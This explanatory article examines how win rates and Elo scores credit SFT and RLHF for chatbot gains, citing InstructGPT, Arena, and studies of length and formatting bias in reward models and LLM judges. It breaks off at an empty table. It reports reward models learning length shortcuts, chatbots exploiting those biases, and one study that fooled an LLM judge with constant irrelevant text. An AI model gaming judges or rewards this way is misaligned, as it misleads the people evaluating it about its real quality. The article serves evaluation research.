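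Raters compared each model's outputs with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose because it ranked near the middle. From worst to best, the order was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO. For the version it named InstructGPT, OpenAI mixed some pretraining text into the PPO training to limit the drop in its benchmark scores, and this made little difference to the raters' preferences.

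In the best-known result on model size, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size. However, InstructGPT had gone through both SFT and RLHF, and GPT-3 through neither, so the result reflects the combined effect of the two stages.

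Christiano and Habryka were arguing about the step from SFT to RLHF, for which the paper reports a win rate of 73.4% against "our baseline", evidently the SFT model. The table lists this figure with InstructGPT's other direct comparisons, all with models of 175 billion parameters. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, and OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

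| InstructGPT's opponent | Win rate | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 301 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 | 156 |
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 | 176 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 | 220 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 | 230 |

If Elo points are additive, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, RLHF accounts for 176 (58%) of the 301 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and SFT accounts for the other 125. The few-shot prompt alone adds 145 points.

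But these figures are inconsistent. They put the prompted GPT-3 20 points above the SFT model, whereas the raters put it below, though the margins of error are wide enough to explain that conflict. The FLAN and T0 models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which places them 149 and 175 points below it. InstructGPT, at 176 points above the SFT model, should then have beaten them 87% and 88% of the time, but it won 78% and 79%, a difference that the margins of error can't explain.

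We can also run the calculation in reverse, estimating the gap between InstructGPT and the SFT model only from their results against FLAN and T0. This gives 71 or 56 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 60% or 58%. RLHF's contribution is therefore 176 points when raters compare the two models directly, but well under half that when we estimate it through other models. Both results come from the same study, and the larger favors Habryka's side of the argument while the smaller favors Christiano's.

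### Comparing a model with its own successor

Arena's votes show a similar but smaller discrepancy. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and compared related models' results with the predictions from their Bradley–Terry scores. Between versions of one model, the log odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as between unrelated models with the same gap in scores. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

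One explanation goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 work on choice. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so nearly everyone who can hear a difference will choose the better one. Choosing between two different pieces is more a matter of taste, so people's choices vary more. Likewise, two versions of a chatbot often give similar answers, and one version may be consistently better where they differ. The Arena data fit this account, since votes were more decisive between models whose answers had similar wording or formatting. Votes between versions of the same chatbot also ended in ties more often, at 44% compared with 35% for unrelated models.

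An SFT model and the RLHF model built on the same base are closely related, so this effect may account for part of the 176 points. It can hardly explain all of the 2.5- to 3-fold discrepancy. The Arena multiplier also depends on how ties are counted, and falls to about 1.2 when they count as half wins.

The direct win rate is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know whether the new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure it to within about three percentage points. But points between closely related models don't add up, so they can't be used to divide a total gain between stages.

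Some of the RLHF advantage behind the InstructGPT study's 73.4% may also come from the training prompts rather than the method. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used for SFT, while customers wrote 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model and all of those used for PPO. The test prompts also came from customers, so RLHF training used far more of the kind of request in the test.

The comparison also doesn't strictly show the same model before and after PPO, because PPO started from a different SFT model. The SFT model in the test was trained for 16 passes through the example answers, while the one PPO started from was trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

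### Small wins, large losses and easy opponents

A win rate records which answer was better but not by how much. A model that words its answers slightly better than its opponent on 73 prompts and makes a serious mistake on the other 27 has a win rate of 73%, the same as a model with 73 large wins and 27 trivial losses. Converting to Elo doesn't help, because Elo points measure how consistently raters choose one model, not how much they gain from the choice. Win rates alone therefore can't show whether RLHF's main benefit was fewer bad answers, a suggestion made during the 2023 dispute. Ratings on a scale do record the size of a difference, and in the InstructGPT study the 1-to-7 scores largely followed the same pattern as the preferences.

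Win rates also saturate. An improvement of 92 Elo points raises a model's win rate from 50% to 63% against an equal opponent, but only from 95% to 97% against a weak one. With 500 prompts, the margin of error at a 95% win rate is about two percentage points, so the second improvement could easily go unnoticed. Evaluators can switch to a stronger opponent, but linking the old results to the new ones requires a model such as Bradley–Terry, which has the problems already described.

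The choice of prompts can reverse a ranking. Ouyang and colleagues also had the models continue the beginnings of sentences, many of them chosen to provoke toxic text. Raters liked the SFT model's continuations least, although it had beaten plain GPT-3 on customers' requests. The researchers suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or broken continuations. A base model already continues text, so a test made up of such prompts would give SFT a negative contribution.

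### Whose preferences?

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group, who had supplied none of it, agreed about 77% of the time. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the first, so the model hadn't merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it. Still, OpenAI hired both groups from the same two suppliers, and the first group was mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia.

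Disagreement of this size pulls win rates towards 50%. As a rough calculation, suppose one answer in each pair is better and each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 73% agreement means that $q$ is about 0.84. A model that was better on every prompt would win only 84% of the comparisons, and a win rate of 73.4% would mean that it was better on about 85% of prompts. In reality, raters agree more when the difference is obvious, so 84% is not a fixed ceiling. But a modest win rate can come from a small advantage or from noisy raters, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

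Contractors sometimes disagree because they have to guess what the user wanted. OpenAI's contractors saw each prompt without its context and marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of test prompts. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so OpenAI couldn't tell which prompts people would disagree on.

Arena avoids the guessing because the voter wrote the prompt. But its voters differ, and an aggregate score hides this. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the models separately for each of the 115 people in an Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.43 with traditional Elo ratings, which are adjusted after every vote, and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, which are fitted to all of a person's votes at once.

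Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings are misleading for most users, but the lower figure only weakly supports this. These users asked about 59 questions each on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of each person's votes. Even people with identical tastes would produce quite different rankings from so few votes, and Bradley–Terry scores become extreme when a model has won or lost every comparison. The study's confidence intervals describe the average across users and don't separate differences in taste from this noise. Simulating 115 users who all share the overall preferences and cast the same numbers of votes would be a useful check.

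The researchers also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their questions. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than using the average user's ratings for everyone. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real, but the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen the predictor's design based on its results for those same users.

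Evidence from groups of voters is stronger because it rests on more votes. Moondra and colleagues examined about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages and found that votes agreed much more within a language than across the whole dataset. Grouping votes at random or by type of task had much less effect on agreement. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last of 52 models among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

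They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each such vote another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. If one model wins 64% of the time, this happens even when every voter has the same tastes and the winner depends only on the prompt.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking method for users with divided preferences, which aims to ensure that no large group would collectively prefer some lower-ranked model to everything near the top. The credit a training stage earns from its win rate also depends on the population in which it was measured. OpenAI used overwhelmingly English prompts and English-speaking raters, and the gain from RLHF might have been larger or smaller in another population.

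### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and from 2023 researchers increasingly used language models to choose between answers. AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit from Stanford, imitated human annotators so that people could test preference-training methods cheaply. AlpacaEval applied the idea to ranking models, and Arena-Hard later did the same with difficult requests from real users, selected to separate the strongest systems. Model judgements cost much less than human ones, and Bakshi and colleagues collected 138,400 of them from four inexpensive models for one side experiment.

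Strong LLM judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other, according to a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues that Bakshi and colleagues cite. This is only partly reassuring, because a single judge applies any odd preference to every comparison, while a large group of raters would dilute one member's. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. An evaluator can deal with order by showing each pair in both orders, but length is harder to deal with.

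Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company tries to keep its judge's ratings close to people's. Every two weeks while training its open-weight model Beam, Reflection collected new human ratings of answers to 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators scored each answer on nine qualities, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and compared it with another model's answer. Reflection averaged the ratings of the three who agreed most, then searched for the wording of the judge's instructions that best reproduced these labels. The resulting judge agreed with the labels more closely than human raters agreed with one another.

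This procedure is demanding, but dropping the two annotators who disagreed most with the others makes the target more uniform than actual opinion. The judge needed regular updates because people's priorities changed as the model improved. Coverage mattered most when annotators rated early, weak versions, and focus mattered more later. A judge tuned only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage.

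Reflection used the judge to compare models with six opponents of varying strength on 455 open-ended prompts, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. These figures agree closely, but they cover only one pairing of nearly equal models, and a judge can get the overall win rate right while being wrong about many individual answers.

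The report also shows how Beam's win rate changed between training stages. Successive rounds of SFT raised its implied win rate against GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37%, or roughly 100 Elo points. The finished Beam scored about 1,044 on a scale that puts GLM-5.2 at 1,000, so the stages after SFT added about 135 points. Preference training was only one part of those stages. The reinforcement learning also rewarded following instructions and admitting ignorance, and Reflection later merged the result with a model trained for coding and reasoning. Some of the SFT examples came from earlier versions of Beam that had already been through reinforcement learning.

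A change to SFT can make later reinforcement learning more effective without raising the SFT model's own win rate. When Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its example conversations to be shorter and less formulaic, the SFT model's Elo score didn't change, but scores rose much faster than before during the same reinforcement learning. An evaluator who measured the model after each stage would have credited the whole improvement to reinforcement learning.

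### Requests without a correct answer

Despite these faults, win rates can be used for most of what people ask chatbots to do. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer requests in the InstructGPT study, while classification and question answering, which are the easiest to score automatically, made up about 18%. A request for a short story about a bear at the beach, for example, has no answer key. Chiang and colleagues even call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

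A test limited to standard language tasks can miss differences in usefulness. The FLAN and T0 models were each trained on roughly a million examples of tasks that researchers use to measure language ability, yet raters clearly preferred the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 examples of what customers and contractors asked for. These preferences also coincided with improvements that raters could identify separately. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

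Satisfaction is a better proxy for usefulness on some requests than on others. Someone who asks for a birthday poem and likes the result has got nearly everything they wanted. But someone who asks a tax question usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and will judge it by how clear and confident it seems. *Who Defines "Best"?* warns that preference votes put only weak pressure on factual correctness, and the same is true when a model is trained on such votes.

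## How length and style inflate the gains from preference training

Preference training can raise a chatbot's win rate without making its answers more useful. Raters tend to favour longer and better-formatted answers, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same tendency. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people or models that judge the finished chatbot share the raters' tendency, they will count the result as an improvement.

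### How one bias enters twice

Suppose a judge gives an answer $y$ the score

$$s(y) = q(y) + b\,\ell(y)$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $\ell$ is its length, and $b$ is the credit the judge gives for length beyond what the content earns. The measured gain from a training stage is then $\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell$. More pretraining or SFT can change the length of a chatbot's answers too, but neither stage selects for the changes that the judge happens to like. Preference training does, because its reward model learned from raters with a similar $b$. The error therefore tends to favour the preference stage, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it.

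Using new raters doesn't remove the effect of length and style. In the InstructGPT study, the contractors who supplied no training data may still have had the same taste for longer answers as those who did. An LLM judge may also agree with people partly because it shares their biases.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 Arena votes. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Some 39% of the preferred answers contained lists, against 32% of the rejected ones, and 7.6% contained bold text, against 4.5%. The differences were larger in about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, where the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239, and 43% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 17% of the rejected ones. These figures alone don't prove bias,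 since stronger models may both write better answers and use more formatting.

Preference training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55.7% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the longer answer $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$ points higher. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the chatbot that maximizes the penalized RLHF objective multiplies the SFT model's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300. Training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

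Preference training amplifies differences in quality in the same way. But a model's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good while differing in length and layout, and layout is much easier to change than content. So the bias can account for a large part of the training signal.

### How much of the gain is length?

The figures of 55.7% and 0.04 in that calculation come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a thorough early study of length in RLHF. The paper uses three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, with upvotes used to determine which answer is preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as an instruction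 to be unhelpful for the rejected reply. The longer response is preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then ran PPO on an SFT version of Meta's Llama-7B. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two models within each bucket. They called the result the non-length reward gain:

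$$\text{NRG} = \sum_k w_k \left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is a model's average reward in bucket $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of all answers that fall in that bucket. If PPO only made answers longer, every difference in brackets would be zero, even though the overall average rose.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
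| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same share, with a stronger drift penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, PPO more than doubled answer length, which accounted for nearly all the gain. But the 2% figure is shaky because few of the PPO answers were as short as the SFT answers, which left little to compare within buckets. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained models with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The 15% from that run is probably the better estimate for WebGPT. The share on Stack is high because the SFT answers there were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

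These are shares of the reward model's score, not of usefulness. The method also counts any gain that comes with extra length as a length gain, even when the response is 20 tokens longer because it includes a useful fact.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for approaching a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

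The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Apart from the choice of a longer target, the training used no information about what people prefer. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters, a panel of OpenAI models, then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Compared with the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
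|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without a drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about four percentage points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be noise. On this measure, training on WebGPT's human preferences worked little or no better than rewarding a target length.

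The last row shows that the simulated raters weren't simply choosing the longer text. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length-only reward did, but those answers did no better than ordinary SFT answers. Removing the drift penalty lengthened the answers further and lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which is improbable under the SFT model, so the chatbot can reach the target length only by writing more descriptively. If so, length-only training improved the answers in a way the simulated raters could recognize.

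Standard PPO also had a much smaller advantage over SFT in Singhal and colleagues' experiments than in the InstructGPT study, where RLHF won 73.4% of comparisons with SFT. Their length target matched a fairly weak form of RLHF, applied to small models with public data and scored by simulated raters. Their results don't show how much of InstructGPT's larger gain a length target could have matched.

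### Why reward models learn length

The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, but the reward models favoured them strongly. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and found a correlation between length and reward of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

To find the cause, they tracked the reward models' predictions for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the predictions stayed close to 50–50, which suggests that the models learned little from them. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, and when they were wrong, the rater had usually preferred the shorter one. Raters' choices are noisy and hard to predict from the content, while length is easy to detect and predicts those choices correctly slightly more often than not. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also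 describes length as a shortcut that reward models learn instead of what people want.

Singhal and colleagues then tried to remove the length shortcut by balancing the data, so that the preferred answer was as likely to be shorter as longer. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it learned almost nothing once length no longer helped. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, and PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. The simulated raters preferred these answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. Preference training can therefore improve answers while shortening them, if the data contain something more useful than length to learn.

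Other remedies were less successful. The stronger drift penalty, rescaled rewards and a direct penalty on length all reduced the win rate somewhat, and the length penalty made training fail on two of the datasets. DPO has no separate reward model, but it also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. By contrast, a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness slightly favoured short answers, and PPO with that model didn't make answers longer. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, so the direction of the bias depends on what the raters were judging.

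### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting is easier than length to study in isolation, because an experimenter can remove it without changing the words. Zhang and colleagues tested several formatting features, making 200 pairs of answers for each that differed only in that feature. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, compared with 87% for links, 87% for emoji and 76% for lists.

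The tested reward models also had strong biases, but not always the same ones. One, FsfairX, chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emoji only 15%. A chatbot trained with it would use more bold text and fewer emoji, and a GPT-4 judge would reward the first change and penalize the second. Style inflates the measured gain only where the reward model and the judge share a bias.

It takes very little data to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing lists from a set of 71,600 preference pairs, and the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, making up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of bold-text pairs raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting,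 so the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have had less effect.

The researchers used these reward models to train chatbots and counted how often the answers contained each feature. DPO on a fixed set of answers increased the use of both bold text and lists. The increase was greater with PPO and with an iterative version of DPO. Both methods repeatedly generate new answers and score them with the same reward model, which gives them more chances to exploit its mistakes.

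There is much less evidence about people's taste for formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked two people to compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullets or similar markup. On average they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is too small to establish the human figure precisely, but the gap suggests that people mildly prefer formatting and LLM judges prefer it more strongly. If so, formatting inflated the gains less in the InstructGPT study, which used human judges, than it does on benchmarks with LLM judges.

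### Style and correctness

Raters can let style outweigh factual errors. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy and other qualities separately made the language models' judgements more accurate, but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. The workers may not have noticed the errors, in which case rating accuracy separately wouldn't have helped them.

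Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined the judge used in Arena-Hard. They had it score answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the correlation between the style score and the overall score averaged 0.999 for a panel of four judges. The correlation with the overall score was 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This suggests that style influences the verdict, but the same judge produced all the scores at once, so a favorable overall verdict may instead have raised the style score.

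In a second test, Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting their highest-scoring model's answers in four ways and having a judge score them again. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered the score by 63%, and giving them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. These changes aren't really comparable in size, since one wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. But a user who relied on the wrong fact would probably have preferred the sarcastic version.

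In the same study, Feuer and colleagues tested what DPO added to copies of Llama-3 8B that had been through SFT on three different datasets. They compared its effect on Arena-Hard scores with its effect on 19 benchmarks with known answers, which they grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
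| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

If we treat the Arena-Hard scores as win rates against the benchmark's fixed opponent, DPO added about 200 Elo points to the Tülu and Magpie models and 80 to the UltraChat model. On the other benchmarks, the only substantial gain was five points in safety for Magpie, and world knowledge fell slightly in all three cases. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would have credited DPO with an improvement in general ability that the other benchmarks don't support. Still, the Arena-Hard gains may not have been all style, because DPO may have improved explanations or writing in ways that tests with fixed answers can't detect.

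The table also complicates the idea that style mainly inflates the gains from preference training. Before any DPO, the Magpie model scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard and the Tülu model scored 4.3, a gap of about 275 Elo points, although the Magpie model did worse on all three other measures. The Magpie examples came from a chatbot that had already been through preference training, so this may be credit leakage, with SFT passing on the style that judges like.

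LLM judges can fail for reasons unrelated to style. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same irrelevant text in reply to every prompt. The text confused the judge about which part of its input was the answer. Constant replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time.

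### When longer answers are better

An obvious objection is that longer answers are often more informative. A fuller answer may cover a case that a short one missed, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. If people want longer answers, a chatbot that gives them is more useful, and correcting for length would give preference training too little credit.

In the sample answers that Singhal and colleagues published, preference training sometimes improved the answer and sometimes mainly made it longer. One question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the PPO model chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why at length. The longer answer is clearly better, but it gives the right choice in its first few words, so the length isn't what made it right. Another question asks why adults don't roll out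 of bed. The SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. Most of what the PPO model added was padding. It listed several possible reasons, digressed into medical conditions and concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

LLM judges can sometimes distinguish useful length from padding. Soumik gave five judges 25 pairs of answers, one complete and one cut short, and they chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. In another 50 pairs, a model had expanded one answer to nearly three times its length without adding content, so an unbiased judge would call them ties. Three of the judges favoured the longer version, and the other two had no clear preference. A win rate can therefore count a preference for padding as well as a justified preference for a more complete answer.

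Even if longer answers are more useful, that is weak evidence for the importance of human preferences. Singhal and colleagues obtained longer answers and similar win rates without using any preference data in training. A developer might also get longer answers by using longer SFT examples or asking for more detail in the prompt. Christiano asked what OpenAI could have achieved without RLHF, so a gain that simpler methods can also produce counts little toward RLHF's contribution.

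### Recent judges

Measurements conflict on how much length bias remains in current judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, which would mean that length bias had practically vanished.

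Soumik tested five of the same models and got very different results. For the pairs with padded answers, Soumik scored each model as the share of choices for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. The scores were 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the true values of the last three could plausibly be zero, but the first two scores are too large to be chance.

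The padded pairs are a better test of bias because they hold the content fixed. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where a longer answer may be better or worse for many reasons. If the longer answers were usually better, even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, so a value near zero is hard to interpret. The researchers limit their finding to the one set of instructions they gave the judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also held the meaning fixed and found that judges that can read both images and text were still vulnerable to wordiness, more so than to the order of the answers.

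Soumik found a stronger and more consistent bias towards formatting. On the same scale, this bias was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. An evaluator who corrected only for length would miss most of the formatting bias.

### Removing the bias from reward models

Statistical corrections can adjust a win rate after the comparisons are over, but they leave the chatbot as it is. Developers can instead try to train a reward model that ignores length or formatting. One well-known method, ODIN, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). During training, their sum has to predict the raters' choices. A second term in the loss,

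$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of answers, pushes the length output to follow length and the quality output to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the chatbot on the quality output alone.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to formatting. Their ordinary reward model chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. The adapted versions lowered both figures to about 50% to 57%, and the better ones lost little or no accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

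Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, started with about 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was clearly longer. They had GPT-4o-mini change the length of the answers but not their meaning, then checked whether a reward model changed its choice. For 47% of the pairs, it did so in more than half of the comparisons. That figure can't be applied to all preference data, because the sample excluded every pair in which the shorter answer had won.

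They then trained new reward models on the rewritten pairs and used them for PPO. Against a fixed opponent, Llama-2-7B-chat, the SFT model won 25.7% of comparisons. PPO raised this to 28.5% with an ordinary reward model and to 32.6% with the best of the new ones, with answers about half as long. The bias had therefore limited what preference training achieved, as well as inflating its apparent gains. But some of the improvement may come from the roughly 400,000 additional training pairs that GPT-4o-mini helped to write. A version of ODIN that Kim and colleagues built for comparison also produced short answers but won only 11.3% of the time.

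Current reward models sometimes overcorrect for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, alongside incorrect answers. An older model scored the wordy versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, scored them lower, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Across all five, the average correlation between length and reward for answers to the same prompt was about 0.10 in size, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and models, but the 2023 figures may no longer apply.

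Other biases have been more persistent. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began by expressing doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also tended to favour answers that a user had already suggested. Developers may have to deal with several such shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

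Removing one shortcut can lead a model to learn another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed the same, so an evaluator who checked only MMLU and answer length would have judged the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases of this kind, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

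## Correcting win rates for length and style

Most evaluators can't retrain the reward model behind someone else's chatbot, but they can adjust the chatbot's win rate afterwards. They usually estimate from many comparisons how strongly the judge's choices correlate with length or formatting, then calculate what the win rate would be if both answers were alike in those respects. AlpacaEval and Arena both publish scores corrected this way.

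### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's creators randomized the order of the answers but at first did not correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models' answers longer.

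Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression, a kind of generalized linear model, to the judge's preferences. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\text{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

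The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the overall difference between the models. In the second part, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, sd is its standard deviation, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's choices depend on this difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. In the last part, $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

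Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero removes the length term, and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows their win rates, in per cent, before and after the correction.

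| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
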